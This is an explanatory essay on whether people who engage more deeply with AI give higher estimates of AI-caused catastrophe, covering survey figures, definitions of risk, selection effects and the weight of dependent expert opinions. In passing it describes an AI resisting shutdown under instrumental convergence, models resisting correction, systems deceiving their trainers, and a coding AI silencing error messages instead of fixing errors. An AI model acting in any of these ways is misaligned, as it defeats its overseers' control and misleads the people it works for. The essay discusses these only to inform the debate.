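# Does deeper technical engagement with AI go with higher estimates of AI catastrophe?

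## Kinds of engagement with AI and kinds of risk estimate

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some put the chance at one in ten or higher, others put it near zero, and both groups include famous scientists. One way to make sense of the disagreement is to ask whether people who have engaged more deeply with AI, or with the arguments about its dangers, tend to give higher estimates.

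The answer matters to people who cannot assess the arguments themselves, because if those who know most about AI also worry most, that is some reason to worry too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasoned roughly this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that climate change had always made him more anxious than AI, but that he knew many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He therefore started reading about AI risk.

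The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with everyone's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, then argued that society should take the views of scientists inside the leading companies seriously because they often notice dangers months before a model reaches the public, as 董 reported for a Chinese financial news site in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*. Campaigners use the same argument. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the danger, collects alarming remarks by prominent AI scientists.

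People can also draw reassurance from the views of those who work in AI. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, points out in its *FAQ* that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax.

Surveys can show whether knowledge of AI and worry about it go together, but it is harder to establish whether the knowledge causes the worry. Neither question makes much sense until one defines what counts as knowing about AI and what risk is being estimated.

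### Four researchers

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, such as write better code, recognise images more accurately or learn from less data. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The worry behind it is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a phrase quoted in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) in a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For example, an AI system that writes code, if told only to make the error messages stop, might switch off the messages instead of fixing the errors.

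Alignment research is part of the wider field of AI safety, which Grace and colleagues distinguish from capabilities research by its main aim of reducing risks. Their examples of safety research include policy work and research on making a model's reasoning understandable to people. Classifying research by its aim is imprecise, though, because teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both better aligned and more useful, and many people at the large companies do both kinds of research.

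"Engagement with AI" can mean at least four things: seniority, experience in alignment research, time spent on the arguments about risk, or specializing in safety rather than capabilities. Four hypothetical researchers illustrate how a person can have some of these without the others.

A widely cited professor of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, has worked in the field for 25 years. She once spent an evening on the extinction arguments and thought them silly. A new alignment researcher finished his degree last year and read a great deal before starting the job. A sceptic who teaches the theory of machine learning has read every major book and paper on AI risk and can say at which step she thinks each argument fails. An engineer trains large models at a company and has picked up the arguments mostly from colleagues over lunch.

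| Invented researcher | Years in AI | Years of alignment research | Hours on the risk arguments | Specialism | Estimated chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision professor | 25 | 0 | 5 | Capabilities | 1% |
| Sceptic | 12 | 0 | 2,000 | Neither | 2% |
| Engineer | 6 | 0 | 40 | Capabilities | 10% |
| New alignment researcher | 1 | 1 | 300 | Safety | 30% |

The fewer years someone in the table has spent in AI, the higher their estimate. But the only person with any experience in alignment research gives the highest estimate. Estimates also rise with hours of reading from the professor to the engineer to the alignment researcher, but the sceptic has read more than the other three combined and gives a lower estimate than the alignment researcher. A journalist could use this table to report truthfully either that experts worry more or that they worry less, depending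 on how they measure expertise.

Real people's risk estimates are just as hard to match to their kind of engagement with AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are both deeply worried, so seniority can hardly explain the difference. Warnings also come from people who have worked on capabilities, not only from safety specialists. Coxon, for example, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

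It matters which kind of engagement an argument for deference relies on. Bengio's argument relies on access to unreleased models. The engineer in the table may have that access, but the sceptic does not, despite her reading. Gowers had in mind familiarity with the debate, which he describes as a stack of layers: the objections that occur to everyone at first, the standard replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. He says he was on the bottom layer until recently, and compares that position to that of a climate denier who repeats a point others answered long ago. Even a superb mathematician or engineer can be on the bottom layer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise separates skill in machine learning from familiarity with the concepts of AI safety.

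Time spent on the arguments is probably the hardest of the four to measure. AI Impacts asks respondents how much thought they have given to the "social impacts of smarter-than ...", on a five-step scale from "very little" (they cannot remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (it has been a particular interest). The question is reasonable for a short survey, but those impacts include unemployment as well as extinction, and a person can think a lot about a subject without encountering the best argument against their own view.

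Forecasting skill is separate from all four kinds of engagement. Grace and colleagues say that the people they survey are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. For forecasting skill, researchers often turn to superforecasters, generalists who have top records in past forecasting tournaments but usually no special training in AI. Those records cover questions that resolve soon, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared superforecasters, whose forecasts might be trusted for their record, with specialists, whose forecasts might be trusted for their knowledge of the subject.

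### What the estimates are estimates of

AI researchers often talk about "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios calls doom a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, and the estimates it reports are hard to compare. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hinton has put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, and Amodei's could include outcomes in which no one dies.

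Even one person's estimates can be hard to compare. In 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his personal estimate of what he called the existential threat, a remark quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. In September 2026, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable. He may have changed his mind in between, and he may also have been answering a narrower question.

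An estimate of catastrophic risk needs a stated event. Extinction, meaning that no humans are left alive, is the clearest. Grace and colleagues ask instead about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts added disempowerment to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived, for example as dependants of machines that they could never again overrule. AI Impacts concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability is for literal extinction.

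In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the proposal that an existential catastrophe is simply the extinction of the human species. One of her objections is that humanity will inevitably die out at some point, so people cannot be trying to prevent extinction as such. They want to prevent a premature end, or the loss of a future that would otherwise have been good.

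The XPT defined "catastrophic risk" as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within five years. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains this definition in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Future observers could check whether the threshold had been met, but it excludes some extreme outcomes. A disaster that killed half of humanity at a steady rate over forty years would not count, because it would kill only about 8% in each five-year period. A bloodless and permanent machine takeover would not count either, though it meets the disempowerment definition. A forecaster can therefore give a high number on one of these questions and a low number on the other without contradicting herself. In a later project, Karger's group used a broader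 set of bad outcomes, which included extinction and cases where AI caused both a halving of the population and a large fall in wellbeing.

A risk estimate should also specify the cause of the catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked one version of their question about "future AI advances" and another about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". If a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a plague, the result would fit the first wording but not the second. A consistent respondent should therefore give the control version a probability no higher than the general one.

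The questions also differ in the period they cover, which may be ten years, the years to 2100, the next hundred years, the next thousand years, or unlimited. The same belief can therefore produce very different figures. Someone who thinks AI carries a constant 0.2% risk of extinction every year, starting now, should answer about 2% for the next decade, 18% for the next century and 86% for the next thousand years.

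Some questions also ask people to take the arrival of advanced AI for granted. Grace and colleagues, in their repeated Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), have respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then spread 100% across outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. A probability of this kind is conditional, and to turn it into an ordinary one you have to multiply by the chance that the condition comes true. If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems,

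P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given advanced AI by 2100).

Two researchers may both think that advanced AI, if it arrives by 2100, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one thinks it is 90% likely to arrive by then and the other 10%, their overall estimates would be 18% and 2%, and they would differ only because the researchers disagree about timing.

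The conditions also differ between studies. Field's survey uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Karger's later project had forecasters consider systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. A machine could meet Field's definition and still be unable to do plumbing, which HLMI includes.

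People often leave out the conditions when they repeat public statements. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, most people could die. His claim about deaths depends on both conditions and refers to most people, not everyone. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This second statement does not assume a particular kind of AI, and it does not estimate deaths.

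Some researchers think that careful wording cannot fix such questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions named no mechanism for extinction and left it unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. The objection about mechanism seems weaker, because people can sensibly estimate their chance of living to ninety without listing what might kill them first. The objection about capabilities is harder to answer, because two respondents who picture very different machines are not really disagreeing when their estimates differ.

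### Medians, means and correlations

Surveys reduce hundreds of answers to one or two figures, usually a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 2%, 7% and 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 20%, even though four of the five answered 7% or less.

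Answers about catastrophe tend to have this lopsided shape because no estimate can be below zero and a few are very high. If the most worried of the five lowered their estimate from 90% to 40%, the mean would halve to 10% and the median would not change. The median is a better guide to what a typical member of a group thinks, while the mean also reflects how strongly a minority is worried. Two groups' means can differ because the groups differ throughout or because one has a few more people at the top of the scale, so it is worth checking which.

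A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together across a set of people. The usual coefficient runs from −1, where one falls in exact step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to +1, where both rise in exact step. It does not measure how large the differences are. If every extra year in the field went with a risk estimate exactly 0.01 percentage points higher, the correlation would be +1, but forty extra years would go with an estimate only 0.4 percentage points higher.

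A correlation across a whole sample can also be absent within each group. If alignment researchers had all read for 200 to 400 hours and all estimated the risk at 20%, while capabilities researchers had all read for 10 to 50 hours and all estimated it at 5%, hours and estimates would correlate strongly across the two groups combined. Within each group, however, estimates would not vary with hours, so the data would not show that another hundred hours of reading would raise a capabilities researcher's estimate.

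The coefficient also does not identify a cause. Reading may have taught people something true about the risk, worried people may read more, or people's friends may have encouraged both the reading and the worry. None of this directly shows whose estimates are right. Nobody can yet check an estimate of extinction by 2100 against the outcome, so nobody has the record of correct answers on this question that would ordinarily demonstrate expertise. Hours of reading could correlate perfectly with worry whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in two.

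## How engagement and high risk estimates can come to go together

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves, whatever their other goals. Field takes the result as a reason to teach people the concepts first. That would be good advice if unfamiliarity explains why some experts are unworried. But experts who are unworried for other reasons have little incentive to learn the concepts, and doing so might not make them more worried.

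The same pattern could also result from who joins or leaves the field, who answers surveys, which arguments people happen to hear, what their employers reward, or who their friends are. Several of these factors probably contribute at once.

### Learning

Suppose the engineer who picked up the risk arguments over lunch has always assumed that people could switch off a misbehaving AI system. She then reads about instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal would be better able to achieve it by staying on, and so might resist being switched off. If the reasoning is sound, she has corrected a mistake and her risk estimate should go up. She might also read further, decide that the argument assumes long-range planning that real systems will not have, and lower her estimate again. Learning therefore produces a positive correlation between engagement and risk estimates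 only if what there is to learn about AI risk is, on balance, bad news.

Reading a lot does not guarantee learning of this kind. Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, separates a subject's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in Goldman's strong sense has unusually many true beliefs about both. Someone who knows only the state of the debate is an expert in a weak sense. Asking people whether they have heard of instrumental convergence tests their knowledge of the debate. The invented sceptic with 2,000 hours of reading and the new alignment researcher with 300 would both pass, but the sceptic puts the risk at 2% and the researcher at 30%, so at least one of them is far wrong about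 the primary question.

### Selection

Imagine 10,000 AI researchers who never change their minds. Of these, 1,000 put the risk at 30% and 9,000 put it at 3%, so the average is 5.7%. Everyone then decides whether to go into alignment research. Of the worried group 20% do, which makes 200 people, and of the others 1% do, which makes 90. The average estimate among the 290 entrants is

(200 × 30% + 90 × 3%) / 290 ≈ 21.6%,

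and among the 9,710 who stay where they are it is

(800 × 30% + 8,910 × 3%) / 9,710 ≈ 5.2%.

A survey would find that alignment researchers give estimates four times as high as everyone else's on average, even though nobody had learned anything. The medians would differ even more, at 30% for alignment researchers and 3% for everyone else.

The size of the gap depends on how unequal the entry rates are. If 10% of the worried group and 5% of the others went into alignment, the average risk estimate would be 7.9% among entrants and 5.6% among the rest. Since mild selection produces only a small gap, selection alone can explain a large one only if worried people are many times more likely to join. That is plausible for alignment research, since preventing a catastrophe is a main reason to do it. It is less plausible for seniority in AI generally, because most people who took up computer vision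 25 years ago were surely not thinking about extinction.

Who leaves a field also affects its average estimate. Suppose that over the next five years half of the 90 unworried alignment researchers leave for other work, while only a tenth of the 200 worried ones do. The remaining 225 average 24.6%. Anyone comparing them with a new intake averaging 21.6% would find that estimates rise with experience in alignment, although no one's estimate has changed. Departures can also lower the average if the most frightened people burn out. When worried people resign from capabilities work, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, the average among those who remain falls.

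Surveys add another round of selection, because most of them include only people who choose to answer. Some AI researchers told Scientific American that they worried the AI Impacts survey was skewed towards alarm, and the magazine reported that AI Impacts was partly funded by organisations that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. Researchers who dislike that movement might well ignore the invitation, which would raise the survey's average risk estimate. But this would create a correlation between engagement and risk estimates only if more and less engaged researchers ignored the invitation at different rates.

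Suppose 1,000 researchers have read a great deal about AI risk and 1,000 have read almost nothing. In each group, 200 people put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 800 put it at 3%, so both groups average 8.4% and reading is unrelated to worry. If 15% of the light readers answer a survey, regardless of their views, their average is still 8.4%. But suppose 40% of the worried heavy readers answer and only 10% of the unworried ones, who are tired of the subject. Then 80 heavy readers of each kind answer, and they average 16.5%, about twice the light readers' figure. A different response pattern would reverse the result. If everyone who is well read or worried answers, and nobody else does, the only light readers in the data are worried ones, who average 30%, while the heavy readers average 8.4%.

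Selection probably also affects what there is to read. A researcher who finds the case for AI risk silly will usually go back to her own work, while someone who finds it convincing may spend a career improving it. Newcomers then find a polished reply to every common objection, but few equally polished objections. Goldman thinks that if one expert can rebut every point and the other cannot, a layperson may treat that as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. The sign is weaker if the ablest opponents stayed out of the debate, but it still has some value. Biologists, for example, have ready answers to the usual creationist objections because evolution happened.

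### Incentives and common causes

An alignment researcher's job depends on somebody thinking the danger is real, while an engineer with shares in an AI company has reason to hope it isn't. These incentives can change what people say in public, what they sincerely believe, or both. Goldman mentions a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded papers reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of papers funded by drug companies. Selection may explain part of that gap, because companies may choose to fund research on their more promising drugs.

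In other cases, something else causes both engagement and worry, and neither affects the other. A student whose closest friends talk about AI risk every weekend may, because of them, both become worried and apply for an alignment job. Temperament could also cause both, if anxious people read more about disasters and give higher probabilities for all of them. A survey could test for this by asking the same people about pandemics and nuclear war. If those who engage most with AI risk give unusually high estimates for everything, temperament becomes a plausible explanation for their AI estimates.

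### Agreement from shared sources

If a hundred alignment researchers all formed their views from the same few books and essays, this shared exposure may make their agreement weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who already knows his opinion would learn nothing more by polling them.

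Goldman supports this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the risk is high. On hearing that some expert, X, believes H, you should multiply the odds of H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

On hearing that a second expert, Y, agrees, you should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H, if H is true and X believes it) / P(Y believes H, if H is false and X believes it).

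If X had an 80% chance of believing H if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, learning that X believes H multiplies the odds of H by four, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 80%. If Y got the idea from X's essay and was equally likely to accept it whether H was true or false, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 80%. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y could agree with X only 40% of the time and still be one, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. But if Y examined the essay and had a 90% chance of accepting a true conclusion and a 60% chance of accepting a false one, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the reader should move to about 86%. If Y were as reliable as X and had reached the conclusion independently, the reader should move to 94%.

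Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can deserve this extra weight. Y may bypass X, for instance by running a separate experiment, as an engineer does when she sees models resist correction in her own tests. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree after finding that the objections fail. A philosopher who spends a month trying to break the argument for instrumental convergence, and fails, is an example of the second.

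A formula from research on forecasting gives a rough size for the discount. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the result for n experts, each pair of whom correlate at r. Together they are worth

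n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. For 100 people and r = 0.3 this comes to 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares, perhaps from a mistake in a book they have all read, and a part that is private. A correlation of 0.3 means that the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance of a person's error, a measure of its typical squared size. Averaging 100 people's estimates shrinks the private part's contribution from 70% to 0.7%, because private errors largely cancel, but leaves the shared part at 30%. The error variance of the average is therefore 30.7% of a single person's, about the same as if you had averaged 3.3 independent people's estimates. Ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent people, and a thousand to only 3.3, since the total can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

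This calculation assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair's errors correlate to the same degree. But a few members of a group may have reached their views separately, and they then deserve more weight than the rest. The result also depends heavily on r. At 0.05, the hundred people would count as about 17 independent ones, and at 0.6, as fewer than two. Nobody knows the right value for estimates of extinction risk, because r describes how people's errors correlate, and measuring those errors requires knowing the correct answer. Agreement alone doesn't reveal r. Two good thermometers in one room agree because they measure the same air, even if their errors are unrelated.

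For the same reason, the correlations between experts' judgments in other fields are only suggestive. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast its page sales. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between judgments, not between errors, so some of the agreement must come from the experts being right.

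Broomell and Budescu also built a model of why experts agree. In it, each expert weighs a set of clues, with some random error, and agreement depends heavily on how correlated the clues are. If all the clues point the same way, experts agree even when they rely on different ones. For example, one alignment researcher might worry mainly about self-preservation and another about systems that deceive their trainers. If both arguments assume that future systems will pursue long-term goals, the two researchers are less independent than they look.

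In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) derives the same expression for people who forecast probabilities, also assuming that the log odds of their forecasts follow bell curves. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters give probabilities of 70% and 80% for an event that seemed a toss-up beforehand. If they are independent, Kahn's formula puts the combined probability at about 90%, higher than either forecast, because each brings separate evidence. If their judgments correlate at 0.95, the combined probability is about 76%, between the two forecasts.

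Seeing other people's estimates can create this dependence. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues as support that people who see one another's predictions give more similar ones, and that the crowd can become less accurate. AI researchers can now read one another's p(doom) in the news. Outsiders may also fail to correct for this dependence. In a preregistered experiment with 200 people, *Social influence and informational independence* found that participants gave dependent opinions as much weight as independent ones, although an earlier study had found that people give dependent opinions less weight.

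### When dependent agreement still counts

Philosophers disagree about the principle behind the guru example. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey makes a related case in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence", a chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Lackey distinguishes people who rely on a source autonomously from people who parrot it. An autonomous believer assesses whether the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already knows. Lackey holds that such a believer's agreement adds support even though she got the belief from someone else. A parrot's agreement adds none, but Lackey attributes this to the parrot's irrationality, not to dependence itself.

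Barnett replies with an example. Dawn tells a chicken's sex by its head movements, and millions of other people tell it by the strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions all say it is male. Everyone is rational, and the millions may never have met or copied anyone. An outsider should still think the two sexes about equally likely, because the millions of answers amount to one use of one method.

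Barnett concludes from this that how much a second person's agreement adds depends on whether an outsider should have expected it in advance. If one person's belief makes another's certain, the second belief adds nothing, even if the two people have never been in contact. AI researchers on different continents could therefore be dependent simply because they reason in the same way. Barnett's account is also compatible with much of what Lackey says, because a person who really checks a claim might have rejected it, so nobody could have been sure in advance that they would agree.

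Barnett considers two people who are each right five times out of six. One person's opinion alone justifies 83% confidence. If the other always copies, their agreement still justifies only 83%, but if they are independent, it justifies 96%. If they have different blind spots and so seldom make the same mistake, their agreement justifies more than 96%, and if they never make the same mistake, it justifies certainty. An alignment researcher and a sceptical economist who know quite different things might be such a pair, so if they came to agree about AI risk, that could be more informative than agreement between two people who had never met.

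Barnett also considers a case very like that of a newcomer to AI safety, in which Beth thinks of an argument and convinces Chad. How strongly Chad's agreement supports the argument depends on how likely he was to accept it if it was good, compared with if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that he would have accepted any argument from her, his agreement is very little evidence that this one is good.

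Shared exposure is not a problem if the arguments are good and the audience can tell. Most mathematicians who believe there are infinitely many primes learned the same short proof as students. Their agreement is excellent evidence, because so many competent readers would have found a flaw in the proof. Arguments about AI risk are much less exact, and even clever readers may not reliably spot a bad one. Goldman would not let an outsider simply assume that they do. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we may treat experts as independent unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman answered that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party.

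### Telling the processes apart

If each process acted alone and produced a positive correlation between engagement in AI safety and risk estimates, it would leave different traces elsewhere.

| Process | Beliefs at entry | Change within a person | Response to assigned exposure | Forecasting accuracy on AI | Agreement by separate routes | Views of those who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Like other researchers' | Rise with understanding | Rise after sound arguments, little after flawed ones | Better | Common | Stay higher than at entry |
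| Selection into the field | Already higher | None | None | No better | No clear prediction | Like those who stay |
| Selection out of the field | Like other researchers' | None | None | No better | No clear prediction | Lower than those who stay |
| Selection into answering | Like other researchers', if everyone answers | None | None, if everyone answers | No better | No clear prediction | Like those who stay, if everyone answers |
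| Shared exposure | Like other researchers' | Rise after meeting the arguments | Rise after sound and flawed arguments alike | No better | Rare | Stay high until they meet rival arguments |
| Incentives | Like other researchers' | Rise after taking the job | None without a reward | No better | Rare among people with other incentives | Fall once the reward ends |
| Common cause | Already higher | None from engagement itself | None | No better, unless the cause also improves judgment | Only where people share the cause | Like those who stay |

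"Assigned exposure" means that a researcher randomly assigns who reads the arguments. Because people do not choose their own group, their earlier beliefs cannot explain an average difference between the groups afterwards. Such an experiment can show that reading the arguments raises estimates, but it can separate learning from shared exposure only if some participants read flawed arguments that are similarly polished. The researcher would also have to decide which arguments are flawed, which is itself disputed in the debate over AI risk.

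Forecasting accuracy is a more direct test of whether experts are right. Goldman thinks past records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts, because anybody may later be able to answer questions that only experts can answer today. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. The question of whether AI will cause extinction never becomes this easy to check, so researchers have to use questions such as how soon models will pass some test. Accurate forecasts on those questions are evidence that a person understands AI progress, but weaker evidence that the person can judge whether an AI system would turn against its makers.

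People who have left the field can help show whether incentives explain high estimates, since they no longer have a job there to protect. If a former alignment researcher now working in insurance still puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% ten years later, salary is probably not the reason. But people who leave are also an unusual group, and some may have left because they changed their minds, so it helps to have their estimates from before they left.

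These predictions need careful interpretation, because a process whose name suggests bias can still lead to accurate beliefs. The example of the 10,000 researchers doesn't show whether the worried 1,000 were right. Perhaps they had thought harder than everyone else, saw a real danger and went to work on it. Doctors who suspect that a treatment is harmful are more likely than their colleagues to study its side effects, and that is no reason to doubt their suspicion. The same question arises about climate scientists and philosophers of religion. Answering it would require studying people before they chose a career, to see whether the better informed or the better forecasters among them were already more worried.

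Even then, a researcher's move into alignment is not further evidence about the risk. Someone who has already taken into account the views of all 10,000 researchers should not count 200 of the worried ones again just because they now work on alignment.

Selection can also hide learning that lowers people's estimates. Suppose the 290 entrants discover that the problem is more tractable than they had feared, and each cuts their estimate by a quarter. Their average would fall to 16.2%, still about three times the figure for everyone else. In a single survey, it would look as if working on alignment makes people more worried, even though it had reassured every one of the entrants.

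A missing correlation is no easier to interpret. Suppose people who joined AI twenty years ago first put the risk at 4%, then raised their estimates to 10% because of what they learned on the job. People who join today, after years of public alarm, start at 10%. A survey would find no difference between the groups, even though experience had more than doubled the senior group's estimates. Working with AI can also push one person's estimate in both directions. It may lead her to expect powerful systems sooner, which raises her estimate, and to trust the available safeguards more, which lowers it. To detect either pattern, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly over the years and ask when they expect powerful systems and how much they trust the safeguards, as well as how high they think the risk is.

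## Years in the field, citations and place of work

Seniority and employer are the easiest kinds of engagement to measure because both appear on a CV. People can work in AI for decades without thinking about extinction, so if risk estimates rose with seniority, that would suggest that ordinary experience of AI makes people worry. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI, which recorded respondents' places of work, years in the field and citation counts.

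### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 2,778 people took the survey in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. The team had first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone.

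Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey short. But almost everyone answered two about outcomes as bad as extinction. One was about HLMI's long-run effects, and its worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
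|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A typical published AI researcher in 2023 therefore thought such a catastrophe unlikely but well worth taking seriously. A much more worried minority raised the mean estimates. On the HLMI question, one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

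### Universities, companies and frontier laboratories

Researchers in industry and in academia both had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment and 5% for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, with a median of 12.75% compared with 10% among academics.

This is decent evidence against a large difference between academics and industry researchers, but medians can miss a moderate one because many people give the same round-number answer. If a fifth of each group answered exactly 5%, and 35% of academics and 45% of industry researchers answered higher, both medians would be 5% despite the 10-point difference.

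"Industry" is also a broad category, covering both researchers who improve a retailer's product recommendations and those who train the most capable models at frontier companies. Bengio argues for listening to company scientists because they have access to unreleased models, but most people in industry do not.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than frontier researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how common either view is, but they suggest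 that ESPAI's division into industry and academia may miss a real disagreement between frontier researchers and academics. This disagreement matters for risk because people who expect explosive growth will usually expect less time to fix mistakes. Frontier researchers may expect explosive growth because of what they see at work, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected it.

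Some very senior people at these companies have publicly expressed worry. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. Because employees chose whether to sign, the number of signatures also doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

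Industry and academic researchers may differ more clearly on questions that affect companies' business. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of AI researchers in industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more inclined to require the original creator's explicit permission.

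### What seniority predicts

Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI to arrive. This result is about timing, so it does not show whether senior researchers are more worried than junior ones. The 2024 preprint breaks down estimates of extinction risk by employer, region of undergraduate study and how much respondents had thought about the subject, but not by time in the field or citations.

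Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are a poor substitute for estimates of its risk. A veteran and a doctoral student might both expect HLMI in the 2040s, but the veteran might put the risk at 1% because she has watched earlier alarms about AI fade, while the student puts it at 20%. Timing should matter even less for ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI, because the question assumes HLMI will arrive.

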